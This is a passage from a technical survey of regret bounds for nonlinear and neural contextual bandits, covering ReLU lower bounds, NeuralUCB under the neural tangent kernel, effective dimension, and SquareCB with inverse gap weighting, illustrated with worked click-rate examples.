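The best action is x = θ*, which has a reward of 1. The score xᵀθ* is the cosine of the angle between x and θ*, so an action has a nonzero reward only if it is within 18.2 degrees of θ*. Two regions of this size do not overlap if their centres are at least 36.4 degrees apart. Nine non-overlapping regions fit around the circle in two dimensions, and more than 20,000 fit on the sphere in 20 dimensions.

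If θ* is known to be the centre of one of these 20,000 regions, the search takes about 10,000 rounds on average, because each action lies in at most one region and a reward of zero rules out at most one candidate. If θ* can be anywhere, the search takes far longer, because a single region covers only about one part in 40 billion of the sphere. The probability that a million trials produce any nonzero reward is then at most about 1 in 40,000. No algorithm can do better, because every reward is zero until the first success and the learner has nothing to adapt to. By comparison, with a linear reward and no noise, 20 trials would reveal θ* exactly.

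This is a generalized linear reward with only 20 unknown weights and a known link. The link has slope zero below 0.95, so κ = ∞. If a class of networks contains such a unit, a guarantee that covers every network in the class must allow for an exponentially long search.

The same construction gives the general lower bound. Li, Foster and their co-authors place as many vectors on the sphere as possible with pairwise inner products of at most 1 − ε. They give each vector u its own unit, relu(uᵀx − (1 − ε)), which outputs ε at u and zero at all the other vectors. If the true reward is zero everywhere, observing zero at the vectors tried so far doesn't rule out a reward of ε at the next one. For units whose weights and offset together have length at most R, the eluder dimension is at least (R/(4ε))^(d/2), which is 10 billion for R = 2, ε = 0.05 and d = 20.

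Dong and colleagues found the exponential growth independently and proved two stronger statements. When the rewards are given by a network with one hidden layer, every algorithm needs exponentially many rounds in d to find the best action in the worst case, even without noise. Optimism can take exponentially long even when the true reward is linear, because the class also contains functions equal to the truth plus a narrow spike in some direction the learner has not tried. An optimistic learner keeps looking for these spikes, although it could have found the best action of the linear reward quickly.

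They instead aim for a local maximum, an action that no small change would noticeably improve. Their algorithm, ViOlin, repeatedly plays the action that its current model ranks highest, and trains the model to predict both the reward and how it changes near that action. For two-layer networks, its regret relative to an approximate local maximum is of order T^(3/4). This bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the actions, but it requires rewards without noise, which rules out clicks. It is also uninformative for the ReLU unit above, where every action outside the region of positive reward is a local maximum with a reward of zero. The bound is more useful when every local maximum is also a global one. This holds, for example, if the activation is convex and increasing and all output weights are negative, and the ordinary regret is then of order T^(7/8).

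### When the eluder dimension overstates the difficulty

A problem can have an exponential eluder dimension and still be easy to learn. The offset in the ReLU example can be written as a constant feature with value −0.95, so the eluder dimension is also exponential for units without an offset, relu(xᵀθ). But if the learner can play −x whenever it can play x, it can estimate θ* as in a linear bandit. Since relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, the difference between the two expected rewards is the linear score. The original example is hard because the constant feature is fixed at −0.95, so the learner cannot play −x.

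The eluder dimension doesn't reflect this difference because it never falls when we add actions. But extra actions can make learning much easier, as in an example by Foster and Rakhlin. Suppose there are 1,024 unrelated actions and ten informative ones, each of which reveals one binary digit of the best action's number and has a reward of 0 or −1. Playing each informative action a few times identifies the best action, with a regret of perhaps a hundred. An optimistic learner never plays the informative actions because their rewards are known to be at most 0, and its regret is of order √(1,024 T), or 32,000 over a million rounds.

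Rewards of the form 1 − relu(xᵀθ) also form a class with exponential eluder dimension. For these concave functions, an algorithm that weighs information against reward directly, instead of using optimism, has regret of order √T times a power of d.

Other complexity measures are also exponential for units with an offset. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) defines a dimension that is never larger than the eluder dimension, and proves exponential upper and lower bounds for shifted ReLU rewards. These bounds agree with the direct search argument above.

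### Links that are flat in places

Some links fall between a logistic link and an isolated spike because they are nearly flat where a learner starts and steep near the best action. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2023) studied such links in *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits*. The reward for an action x is f(xᵀθ*) plus normal noise of variance 1, where f is known, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The weight vector θ* has length 1, and the actions are all vectors of length at most 1.

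For f(z) = z³, the best possible regret is of order

min(T, d³ + d√T),

up to logarithms. With d = 20 and constants ignored, regret grows in proportion to T for the first 8,000 rounds. It then stays at about that level until around round 160,000, after which the term d√T takes over.

The first phase is long because a random action of length 1 has a score of about 1/√d, or 0.22, and its reward is the cube of that, or 0.011. With noise of variance 1, the learner needs about 1/0.011², or 8,000, observations to distinguish this reward from zero. Once the learner has an action with a slightly positive score, it can test small changes and keep those that raise the reward. The link gets steeper as the score grows, so each improvement takes fewer rounds than the last. When the score reaches about ½, the learner can treat the problem as a linear bandit.

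Optimism is slower here because it plays the action that is best under some candidate θ in the confidence set, and in high dimensions most candidates are nearly perpendicular to θ* and to the actions played so far. A candidate leaves the set only when the total squared difference between its predictions and the fitted model's on past actions reaches order d. Each past action contributes only about f(1/√d)² = 1/d³, so this takes about d⁴ rounds, or 160,000 for d = 20, compared with 8,000 for the best algorithm. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this lower bound for a version of UCB that resolves ties unfavourably, and for methods that treat a regression procedure as a black box and use only a guarantee on its prediction error.

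The theory also covers the spike. The lower bound on the length of the first phase is d times an integral of 1/f² over the scores the learner must pass through. For the ReLU unit, f is zero at all of these scores, so the integral is infinite unless T is exponential in d. But once the learner finds an action well inside the region where the reward is positive, the reward is linear there and the rest of the problem is easy.

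If the link is unknown but increasing, a learner can still rank actions, because it only needs the direction of θ* and can find this direction without knowing the link. For features with independent standard normal entries, the average of reward × x equals θ* times the average slope of the link, by Stein's lemma. This is one way to explain the inverse average slope in the regret bound of *Single Index Bandits*. For the logistic link and scores with a standard normal distribution, the average slope is about 0.21, so its inverse is about 5, compared with κ = 150 for S = 5.

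The paper proposes two algorithms for increasing links, STOR and ESTOR, and extends them to problems with many features of which only a few matter. A third algorithm, GSTOR, handles links that need not be increasing, but its analysis assumes normally distributed features. An average slope helps only if typical actions fall on the sloping part of the link. For the ReLU unit above, with actions spread evenly over the sphere, the average slope is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a factor equal to its inverse would be about two billion.

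For networks with one layer of ReLU units, *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves regret of order √T, up to logarithms, without the small effective dimension that results for wide networks assume. This is compatible with the exponential lower bounds on how long a learner may take to find any reward, because a √T bound for a fixed network can have a constant that is exponential in d, or conditions that exclude units that are almost never active. The paper leaves deeper networks and other activation functions to future work.

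## What is proved by treating a wide network as a linear model?

The linear regret proof fails for a network partly because the gradients that replace the feature vectors change whenever the weights change. But if the network is very wide, its weights barely have to move to fit the data, so the gradients stay almost the same. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients, and the linear proof works with small corrections. The resulting regret bounds are of order d̃√T, where d̃ is an effective dimension that replaces the number of weights. The bounds require networks far wider than anyone could build, and d̃ can grow so fast with T that the bound exceeds the largest possible regret.

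### Why a wide network is almost linear

Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output f(x; θ) with respect to its weights, taken at the random starting weights θ₀. Near θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

which is nonlinear in x but linear in θ.

Take a network with m hidden units whose output is (1/√m) × sum of aⱼ relu(wⱼᵀx), where x has length 1. The output weights aⱼ are fixed at 1 or −1, and the entries of wⱼ start as standard normal draws. About half of the units are active, so training can raise the output at x by 1 by moving every wⱼ by 2/√m in the direction of aⱼx. With 10,000 units, each wⱼ moves by 0.02, while the starting scores wⱼᵀx are typically around 1. A unit's gradient changes only if the unit switches on or off, and only the 1.6% of units with scores within 0.02 of zero can switch. The linear approximation at the starting weights is then off by at most about 0.03.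 With 100 units, each wⱼ has to move by 0.2, up to 16% of units can switch, and the error can reach 0.3.

As m grows, the inner product of two gradients, suitably scaled, converges to a function of the two inputs that no longer depends on the random start. This function is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, write it out for one hidden layer of ReLU units and inputs of length 1. With u = xᵀx′,

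k(x, x′) = (2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π.

The kernel is 2 for identical inputs, 1.68 for u = 0.9, and 0.32 for perpendicular inputs. Two inputs with a high kernel value have similar gradients, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

### NeuralUCB step by step

Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, built an optimistic algorithm on this approximation. Each round offers K actions, and an action with features x has expected reward h(x), where h can be any function with values between 0 and 1. The network predicts the reward without a link function. It has L layers of m ReLU units each, and p weights in total.

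1. Draw random starting weights θ₀. The two halves of the network mirror each other and every feature vector contains its features twice, so the output starts at zero for every context.
2. In each round, compute f(x; θ) + β√(g(x)ᵀV⁻¹g(x)/m) for every action and play the one with the highest value. The gradient here is the one at the current weights.
3. Observe the reward and add g(x)g(x)ᵀ/m to V, which starts at λI.
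4. Go back to θ₀ and run J steps of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors plus the penalty (mλ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².
5. Update β.

Apart from the retraining, this algorithm is OFUL with gradients in place of features. With infinite width and complete training, β would equal the radius from the linear proof, R√(2 log(1/δ) + log(det V/λᵖ)) + √λ S. At finite width, the formula for β also includes corrections for the linearization error and for stopping gradient descent early.

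The penalty in step 4 keeps the weights near their starting point. At θ₀ the network outputs zero, so after t clicks or non-clicks its loss is at most t/2. Gradient descent only lowers the loss, so the penalty cannot exceed t/2, and the weights stay within √(t/(mλ)) of θ₀. This distance shrinks as the network gets wider.

The matrix V has p² entries, which is 102 million for a network with 100 inputs and one layer of 100 units. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the diagonal of V in their tests on real data.

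### How a linear model can match any reward function

Zhou and colleagues prove realizability with linear algebra instead of assuming that the true reward comes from a network. The learner sees at most TK contexts over the whole run, and matching their expected rewards exactly takes TK linear equations in the p weights. A solution θ* exists whenever the TK gradients are linearly independent, which is possible because p is much larger than TK. Up to scaling by √m, the shortest solution has length √(hᵀQ⁻¹h), where h is the vector of the TK expected rewards and Q is the TK × TK matrix of kernel values.

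This requires Q to be invertible, so the theorem assumes that its smallest eigenvalue is at least some λ₀ > 0. The assumption holds if no two contexts are parallel. As stated, it fails if a feature vector appears twice, because Q then has two identical rows.

A suitable θ* may be far from θ₀. The constant S in the radius β must be at least √(2hᵀQ⁻¹h), which depends on how smooth the rewards are. Suppose there are only two contexts, and each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.99 with the other. If both have an expected reward of 1, S must be at least 1.4. If one has an expected reward of 1 and the other 0, S must be at least 10, because the gradients are almost the same and only a large change in the weights can separate the predictions. With TK contexts, hᵀQ⁻¹h can be as large as TK/λ₀, so S can grow like √T.

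It stays bounded if h has a finite norm in the function space that the kernel defines. This is another form of realizability assumption, although it covers many more functions than a linear model does.

### The effective dimension

The radius contains log(det V/λᵖ), where V is a p × p matrix, so it could grow with the number of weights. But for any matrix A, det(I + AᵀA) = det(I + AAᵀ), so the same number is the log-determinant of a kernel matrix with one row per played action. It is no larger, up to a small error, than the log-determinant for all TK available contexts. Zhou and colleagues therefore define

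d̃ = log det(I + Q/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

If the features were ordinary d-dimensional vectors instead of gradients, d̃ would be at most d. In general, d̃ is roughly the number of eigenvalues of Q that are large compared with λ.

Suppose a site has a million readers and 20 articles, λ = 1, and each context has a kernel value of 1 with itself. The eigenvalues of Q then add up to 20 million. If ten equal eigenvalues make up nearly all of this sum, d̃ is 8.6. If all 20 million gradients are perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1 and d̃ is about 825,000.

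From here the proof follows the linear one. The squared widths add up to at most order d̃ log(TK), and the regret is of order

d̃√T + S√(d̃T),

up to logarithms, provided that J is large enough. For clicks with S = 1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem's bound is about 340,000 lost clicks when d̃ = 8.6. (The bound for a linear model with ten features was about 200,000.) When d̃ = 825,000, it is about 20 billion.

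The theorem also requires m to exceed an unspecified polynomial in T, K, L, 1/λ₀ and other quantities. The lemma that provides θ* requires m to be of order T⁴K⁴/λ₀⁴. The last step of the proof requires a larger m, because the linearization errors add up to order m^(−1/6) T^(8/3) over all rounds. With λ fixed, they stay below 1 only if m is at least of order T¹⁶, or 10⁴⁸ units per layer for a thousand readers. Zhou and colleagues say that their width requirement is probably not tight, but they used only 20 or 100 units in their experiments, so the theorem does not directly apply to those networks.

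The number of actions K must also be finite. Both Q and the required width grow with K, and the algorithm computes the index of each action separately.

### When the bound exceeds T

*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) shows that the regret bounds for NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling can be of order T or larger under the assumptions of the original papers.

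Neural Thompson Sampling (Zhang, Zhou, Li and Gu, 2021) replaces the bonus with a random draw. For each action, it draws a reward from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's prediction and whose standard deviation is proportional to the action's width, then plays the action with the highest draw. Its regret bound is also of order d̃√T.

The derivation for this algorithm is short. Its bound is at least √T × log det(I + Q/λ), ignoring constants. The log-determinant is the sum of log(1 + eigenvalue/λ) over all TK eigenvalues of Q. Each eigenvalue is at least λ₀, and the algorithm sets λ = 1 + 1/T, which is at most 2. Therefore

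bound ≥ √T × TK log(1 + λ₀/2) ≥ T√T × K λ₀/(2 + λ₀).

For any fixed λ₀, this grows like T^1.5. With a million readers, 20 articles and λ₀ = 0.01, the bound is at least 99 million. It can be below a million only if λ₀ is less than about 0.0001.

How much this matters depends on whether λ₀ can stay away from zero as T grows. It cannot if the number of features d is fixed, because the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at most k(x, x) − k(x, x′) for any two contexts x and x′, and some pair of unit vectors in d dimensions must come arbitrarily close as more are added. But the number of unit vectors that can be kept a given distance apart grows exponentially with d, so with hundreds of features λ₀ could stay constant over any realistic horizon.

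A tiny λ₀ does not solve the problem either. λ₀ is only the smallest eigenvalue of Q, and the effective dimension is small only if nearly all the eigenvalues are close to zero. As λ₀ shrinks, the required width grows like 1/λ₀⁴ and S can grow like 1/√λ₀. The theorem is therefore useful only when nearly all the eigenvalues are close to zero and the rewards are smooth enough to keep S small anyway.

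For NeuralUCB, Deb and colleagues give an example with rough rewards, in which an adversary fixes the contexts and rewards before the first round. If the reward vector h has a component of at least ξ along every eigenvector of Q, with ξ at most 1, the regret bound is at least of order ξ√K T for every choice of λ. A larger λ reduces the log-determinant but increases the term √λ S by at least as much. The paper says h makes a 45-degree angle with every eigenvector, which is impossible with more than two contexts, but the argument only needs the components to be bounded below, and a vector with a large enough norm can satisfy that. So the theorem holds for every bounded reward function but guarantees nothing for functions like these.

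These are lower bounds on an upper bound. They don't show that NeuralUCB or Neural Thompson Sampling has high regret on any problem.

### Growth of the kernel's complexity

In a typical case, the growth of d̃ depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues fall. If contexts are spread over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the i-th eigenvalue of the ReLU kernel is of order i^(−d/(d−1)). A direction matters after T rounds if T times its eigenvalue exceeds about 1, which holds for roughly the first T^((d−1)/d) directions. Kassraie and Krause (2021), in *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret*, prove an upper bound of this order, up to logarithms, on the information gain γ_T, the largest log-determinant that any T contexts can produce. The information gain agrees with the effective dimension d̃ up to logarithmic factors.

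With ten features, γ_T is of order T^0.9. The NeuralUCB bound then scales as T^0.9 × √T = T^1.4, which is weaker than the trivial bound of order T. Even with two features, it scales as T.

Kassraie and Krause fix this problem with SupNeuralUCB, which sorts the rounds into layers as SupCB-GLM does, so the confidence radius no longer has to cover all directions at once. In the version by Salgia and colleagues, the radius is S + 2R√(log(1/δ)) plus terms that vanish as the network gets wider and training gets longer. It has no log-determinant, which removes a factor of √γ_T from the regret bound. For a finite set of K actions, the regret is then of order √(γ_T T), or T^0.95 for ten features.

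This rate is only just below T. Ignoring constants, it allows a loss of about 500,000 clicks over a million readers. The average loss per reader falls like T^(−0.05), so halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many readers. A better algorithm wouldn't help much in the worst case, because *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (2026) proves that √(Tγ_T) is also a lower bound, up to logarithms, assuming only that the reward function has a bounded norm in the kernel's function space.

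A smoother activation function lowers the exponent of T in the regret bound. Salgia and colleagues study units of the form max(0, z)ˢ, where s = 1 is the ReLU, and prove regret of order T^((2d+2s−3)/(2d+4s−4)), up to logarithms. The table shows the resulting bounds for ten features, without constants or logarithms.

| Activation | Exponent of T | Regret after a million rounds | Rounds needed to halve the average regret |
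|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (s = 1) | 0.95 | 501,000 | 1,050,000 times as many |
| s = 2 | 0.875 | 178,000 | 256 times as many |
| s = 3 | 0.82 | 85,000 | 49 times as many |
| Infinitely smooth | 0.5 | 1,000 | 4 times as many |

The bounds in the lower rows also require smoother reward functions, because a smoother kernel has a smaller function space. A site that switches from ReLU to s = 3 gets the better rate only if its true click probabilities are smooth enough.

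The layered algorithms tend to explore too much in practice, as they do for generalized linear models. NeuralGCB, a variant by Salgia and colleagues, sometimes plays a promising action before its confidence width is very small, and its regret is of the same order. It also retrains each layer's network only after a batch of new data, which adds at most the largest batch size times γ_T to the regret.

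### Clicks and the factor κ

A network can also estimate the score h(x) in a logistic model, where the click probability is μ(h(x)). The curvature constant κ then reappears in the bounds. Verma and colleagues earlier proved a bound of order κd̃√T. The variance-weighted methods for logistic bandits would reduce the dependence on κ, but simply using gradients as features puts the number of weights p in their bounds in place of d.

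The reason is a term d log 2 in the inequality of Faury and colleagues for the noise, which becomes p log 2 for a network. It comes from the average over gamblers in their proof. Bae and Lee (2026), in *Neural Logistic Bandits*, avoid the average. They follow a single number, the size of the accumulated noise, from round to round and apply Freedman's inequality, a variance-sensitive bound for sums whose terms may depend on the past. With H as the variance-weighted design matrix and Z as the sum of noise times feature vector, they show that, with features of length at most 1,

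√(ZᵀH⁻¹Z) ≤ 8√(log(det H/λᵖ) × log(4t²/δ)) + (4/√λ) log(4t²/δ)

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of weights enters only through the determinant, which depends on the data.

The constant 8 makes the new bound worse than the older one for small networks. If the log-determinant is 100, t is a million and δ = 0.01, the new bound is about 464 for large λ. The older bound, with the best choice of λ, is 168 for a network with 10,100 weights and 1,665 for one with a million weights. The new bound is smaller for networks with more than about 78,000 weights, and the networks in these theorems are far larger than that.

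Bae and Lee derive two algorithms. NeuralLog-UCB-1 has regret of order d̃√(κT). NeuralLog-UCB-2 weights each past action by the slope of the link at the network's own prediction, and its regret is of order

S²d̃√(T/κ*) + S⁴κd̃²,

leaving out logarithms and terms with a smaller power of d̃. Here 1/κ* is the average slope at the best action over all rounds. This is the same dependence on κ* as for the best logistic bandit algorithms, now with a network. The second term is large, however. In this paper d̃ is the log-determinant itself, without the division by a logarithm. If it is 100, S is 3 and κ is 22, the second term is about 18 million, so the bound tells us nothing about the first 18 million readers even without its constants. The required width is again polynomial in T, and the objections to d̃ apply here too.

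Other papers also prove inequalities without p. In *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025) build up a finite-dimensional subspace of weight space, adding each direction once it has accumulated enough data. The subspace's dimension is at most a constant times the information gain. Inside it they use the inequality of Faury and colleagues, with this dimension in place of p. The remaining directions have so little data that the penalty dominates, and the cruder inequality from the linear proof is good enough. For a log-determinant of 100 and δ = 0.01, their bound is about 156 with the best λ. Its log-determinant ignores the variances, so it can be larger than the one in Bae and Lee's bound. Chugg and Ramdas, and Metelli and colleagues, also published dimension-free inequalities in 2025, and theirs keep the variances. All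 of these results concern linear scores with very many features, so they apply to a network only as far as the linearization does.

### When does the effective dimension stay small?

Zhou and colleagues note that d̃ is at most the dimension of the kernel's function space when that dimension is finite, and that it grows only logarithmically with T in some special cases. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses a neural bandit in training language models, relies on the same argument, that d̃ can stay bounded if the kernel matrix has a low-dimensional structure.

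The effective dimension is small only when the gradients have low-dimensional structure, and low-dimensional contexts don't guarantee this. If 784 pixel values always lie in the same three-dimensional subspace, the ReLU kernel's information gain still grows like T^(2/3), so the NeuralUCB bound scales as T^1.17 and the layered one as T^0.83. In the earlier example, the effective dimension stays near ten if readers and articles fall into about ten types and contexts of the same type are almost identical.

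d̃ also stays bounded as T grows if the same K actions are available in every round, because the kernel matrix then has only K rows. Sun, Wang and Xu (2025) make this argument in reply to Deb and colleagues in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*.

The Neural-ES algorithm trains an ensemble of networks on the same rewards, adding separate random noise to the rewards for each network. In every round it picks one network at random and plays the action that this network ranks highest. Unlike GLM-FPL, Neural-ES keeps the old noise and draws new noise only for the latest reward. This saves computation, but the analysis yields a weaker regret bound, of order d̃^1.5 √T. The ensemble needs of order K log T networks. Whether ensembles can achieve a bound of order d̃√T is an open question.

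A fixed set of K actions is also a much easier problem. A learner that ignores the features and treats the actions as unrelated has regret of order √(KT). The bound for Neural-ES is smaller than this only if d̃ is below the cube root of K, which is about 3.7 for the 50 actions in the paper's simulations. For a bound of order d̃√T, d̃ would have to be below √K, or about 7. A news site does not have a fixed set, because every new reader changes the feature vectors.

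### A linearized network learns no features

The main reason to use a network is that it can learn which features matter, but a linearized network cannot. Its features are the gradients g(x), which the random starting weights determine before the first reader arrives, and the data only determine how to weight them. Salgia and colleagues note that in the infinite-width limit, ridge regression with the kernel gives the same predictions in closed form, so there is no need to train a network.

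Suppose clicks depend only on the reader's age, one of ten features. The ReLU kernel depends on two contexts only through their inner product, so all ten features count equally and the guarantee is still T^0.95. A network whose weights move further from their initial values can align its units with age and ignore the other nine features. The proof doesn't cover such networks, because it requires the weights to stay close to their initial values.

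Zhou and colleagues also describe a simplified algorithm, NeuralUCB₀, that fits only the linearized network, by ridge regression on the starting gradients. Its regret bound is comparable to NeuralUCB's, but they expected NeuralUCB, which trains the full network, to do better, and it did in their experiments. The theory therefore doesn't account for the difference between a trained network and a fixed kernel. They leave an analysis beyond the NTK to future work.

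## Can regret be bounded without a confidence set?

Regret can be bounded without a confidence set if K, the number of actions per round, is small. The SquareCB algorithm takes reward predictions from any regression method and usually plays the action with the highest prediction, but sometimes tries the others. Its regret is of order √(KTR), where R bounds the total squared error of the predictions. With a neural network as the regression method, the bound is of order √K T^(3/4). A 2023 paper claims a bound of order √(KT) for neural networks, but this cannot be right in general.

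### A predictor judged only by its errors

*Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) calls the regression method an oracle because its analysis doesn't depend on how the method works. In each round, the oracle predicts the reward of every action from the data so far. The learner plays one action, and the oracle receives that action's reward. R bounds the expected sum, over all rounds, of the squared difference between the oracle's prediction for the played action and that action's true expected reward.

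Nobody observes true expected rewards, but this error can still be bounded. Suppose the prediction is ŷ, the truth is f, and the reward is f plus noise η. The squared loss of the prediction minus the squared loss of the truth is then

(ŷ − f − η)² − η² = (ŷ − f)² − 2η(ŷ − f).

The last term averages to zero, so the expected excess loss equals the expected squared error. If the model class contains the true reward function, it is therefore enough that the oracle's total squared loss never exceeds that of the best function in the class by more than R.

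For a class of N functions, R can be as small as 2 log N. For linear rewards with d features it is about d log(T/d), or 115 for ten features and a million rounds. The guarantee has to hold for every sequence of contexts and actions, because the learner's choices depend on earlier predictions. It doesn't cover actions the learner never plays.

### How SquareCB chooses an action

Call the action with the highest prediction b. SquareCB plays every other action with probability

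p(a) = 1/(K + γ × gap(a)),

where gap(a) is the prediction for b minus the prediction for a. The rest of the probability goes to b. Abe and Long introduced this rule, now called inverse gap weighting, for linear models in 1999. A large γ means little exploration.

Suppose a site has three articles and γ = 400. The table shows three rounds with different predicted click rates.

| Predicted click rates | Gaps | Probabilities |
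|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 0, 0, 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| 5%, 4%, 2% | 0, 0.01, 0.03 | 79.0%, 14.3%, 6.7% |
| 10%, 5%, 2% | 0, 0.05, 0.08 | 92.8%, 4.3%, 2.9% |

If the predictions are correct, exploring article a loses an expected p(a) × gap(a) clicks per round, which is always less than 1/γ, or 0.0025 clicks. SquareCB keeps the loss below this limit by trying an article less often the larger its predicted gap. An ε-greedy learner explores all articles equally often, and its regret with the same oracle is of order (KR)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

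### Bounding the regret of one round

Write e(a) for the true expected reward of a minus its prediction, and a* for the action that is really best. Substituting these into the definition of regret gives

regret of the round = Σ p(a) gap(a) − gap(a*) + (1 − p(a*)) e(a*) − Σ p(a) e(a),

where the last sum leaves out a*. The first sum is at most (K − 1)/γ, as just shown. For the two terms with errors, the inequality uv ≤ γu²/4 + v²/γ gives a total of at most

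(γ/4) Σ p(a) e(a)² + (1/p(a*) − 1)/γ,

where the sum now includes a*. The rule for p implies that 1/p(a*) is at most K + γ gap(a*). The second term is therefore at most (K − 1)/γ + gap(a*), and gap(a*) cancels. This leaves

regret of the round ≤ 2(K − 1)/γ + (γ/4) Σ p(a) e(a)².

The last sum is the expected squared error of the prediction for the action played. In the second row of the table, suppose the third article's true click rate is 8% instead of the predicted 2%, and the other two predictions are correct. The regret of the round is 0.029. The expected squared error is 0.067 × 0.06² = 0.00024, and the bound is 0.010 + 0.024 = 0.034. If the prediction for the third article were even lower, the learner would play it less often, but the error would be larger whenever it did.

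Summing over rounds gives at most 2KT/γ + γR/4. With γ = √(8KT/R), the expected regret is at most

√(2KTR).

For linear rewards with ten features, 20 actions and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 68,000 clicks. The linear confidence set gives about 200,000, though that bound holds with 99% probability rather than only on average. The proof of the first bound doesn't need the elliptical potential lemma or the eluder dimension.

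The gain is larger where optimism fails. In the earlier example with two actions and 10,000 kinds of reader, an optimistic learner loses 5,000 because it tries the bad action on every new kind. If each kind arrives once, R is at most 2 log(10,001), so SquareCB's regret bound is about 860.

### Generalized linear rewards

For a generalized linear model whose link has slope at most 1, Foster and Rakhlin describe an oracle with R of order κ²d log T, which gives regret of order κ√(dKT log T). This bound has the same factor κ as the GLM-UCB bound, with √(dK) in place of d. The method needs no warm-up or diverse contexts, and later contexts may depend on earlier clicks.

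For clicks, κ disappears from the regret bound if the oracle is judged by log-loss. Foster and Rakhlin note that the reduction allows other strongly convex losses. On average, the log-loss of a predicted click probability exceeds that of the true probability by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities, whatever the slope of the link.

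A suitable oracle is the predictor behind the tightest of the likelihood-ratio thresholds. It averages click probabilities over a normal distribution of weights, reweighted by the likelihood of past clicks. With d = 10, S = 5 and a million rounds, its total log-loss exceeds that of θ* by at most 67, so R is at most 34. With 20 actions, the expected regret is at most about 37,000 clicks, and the bound falls below T after about 600 rounds, compared with about 400 million for GLM-UCB's bound on the same problem. Constructing the confidence set only required knowing how good this predictor is, but SquareCB has to run it, which takes a ten-dimensional integral for every action in every round.

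The regret bounds of the layered algorithms for few actions have a factor of √(log K) where SquareCB's has √K, which makes them smaller by a factor of 2.6 for 20 actions and 12 for 1,000. No method that works with every oracle can avoid √K in general. With K unrelated actions and no contexts, R can be of order log K, yet every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some instance.

SquareCB also tolerates a slightly wrong model. If every prediction of the best model is within ε of the truth, the additional regret is of order ε√K T, compared with ε√d T in the linear analysis.

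A confidence set still helps when the best action is clearly better than the rest. For linear models, regret then grows only like a power of log T. Foster and Rakhlin prove that no algorithm can achieve this for all function classes with a bound that depends on the class only through log N. For every T, they construct a class of at most √(2T) functions with two actions, a gap of ¼ and no noise. Every algorithm has regret of at least √T/16 on some instance from this class.

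### Using ordinary regression

Most regression software fits a fixed data set and has no guarantee for arbitrary sequences. Foster and Rakhlin (2020) left open whether such an offline oracle is enough. A month later, *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) showed that it is enough if contexts are drawn independently from one distribution.

Their algorithm refits only when the number of rounds has doubled, or about 20 times in a million rounds. Between refits, the predictions and γ stay fixed, so a given context always leads to the same action probabilities and the data are independent draws. Each refit uses the data collected since the previous one. If R now denotes the offline oracle's error bound, the regret is again of order √(KTR) under mild conditions.

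The proof is harder than for SquareCB because the fitted model is accurate for the actions that the old probabilities favoured, but the learner then plays with new probabilities. The proof must show that, under the old probabilities, the learner played every truly good action often enough for the fitted model to be accurate about it.

### The number of actions and the exponential lower bounds

The √(KTR) bound is consistent with the exponential lower bounds for a single ReLU unit. In the hard examples behind those lower bounds, the learner can choose any point on a sphere, so K is infinite, or exponentially large if we keep only well-separated points. An oracle for units with d weights can have R of order d log T, so with K = 20 actions per round, the bound gives regret of order √(dKT log T), however many different contexts arrive.

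A simpler example in Foster and Rakhlin's monograph shows the difference between contexts and actions. One of K actions has reward 1 and the others have reward ½. The class has K functions, so log N is only log K, but a learner has to try about half the actions to find the best one, whatever regression method it uses.

If actions share structure, K overstates the difficulty. The monograph replaces it with the decision-estimation coefficient, which is the value of a game. The learner has a reference prediction f̂ and picks probabilities p over actions. An opponent then picks a reward function f from the class to maximize

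average over a drawn from p of [best reward under f − f(a) − γ(f(a) − f̂(a))²].

The opponent's payoff is the learner's regret minus a penalty for differences between f and f̂ on the actions played. The coefficient dec(γ) is the value of this game for the least favourable f̂. An algorithm that plays the optimal p in every round has regret at most T × dec(γ) + γR. SquareCB's rule approximately solves the game for K unrelated actions.

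| Reward class | Size of dec(γ) |
|---|---|
| K unrelated actions | at most K/γ |
| Linear, d features | of order d/γ |
| 1,024 actions plus ten that reveal the best one's number | about 20/γ, if f̂ is in the class |
| N spikes in non-overlapping regions | at least 1 − (1 + γ)/N |

In the third row, the learner plays the ten informative actions with total probability 10/γ and the predicted best action otherwise. Any f with a different best action differs from f̂ on at least one informative action. This difference lowers the opponent's score by 1, which cancels the regret.

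In the last row, take f̂ = 0. Any p gives some region a probability of at most 1/N, and the opponent puts the spike there. The learner rarely plays that region, so the expected reward from the spike and the expected squared difference from f̂ are both small. With the 20,000 regions of the ReLU example, dec(γ) stays above ½ until γ is about 10,000, so the bound is vacuous over short horizons.

The monograph also proves that the coefficient gives a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm, up to estimation error. The optimal p may be hard to compute for a large class, but inverse gap weighting takes only about K operations.

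### Neural networks as the oracle

For a network, the remaining question is how small R can be. If the network is wide enough to behave like a linear model, one gradient step per round gives R of order √T, provided that weights within a fixed distance S of the starting point represent the true rewards. The regret is then of order

√K T^(3/4).

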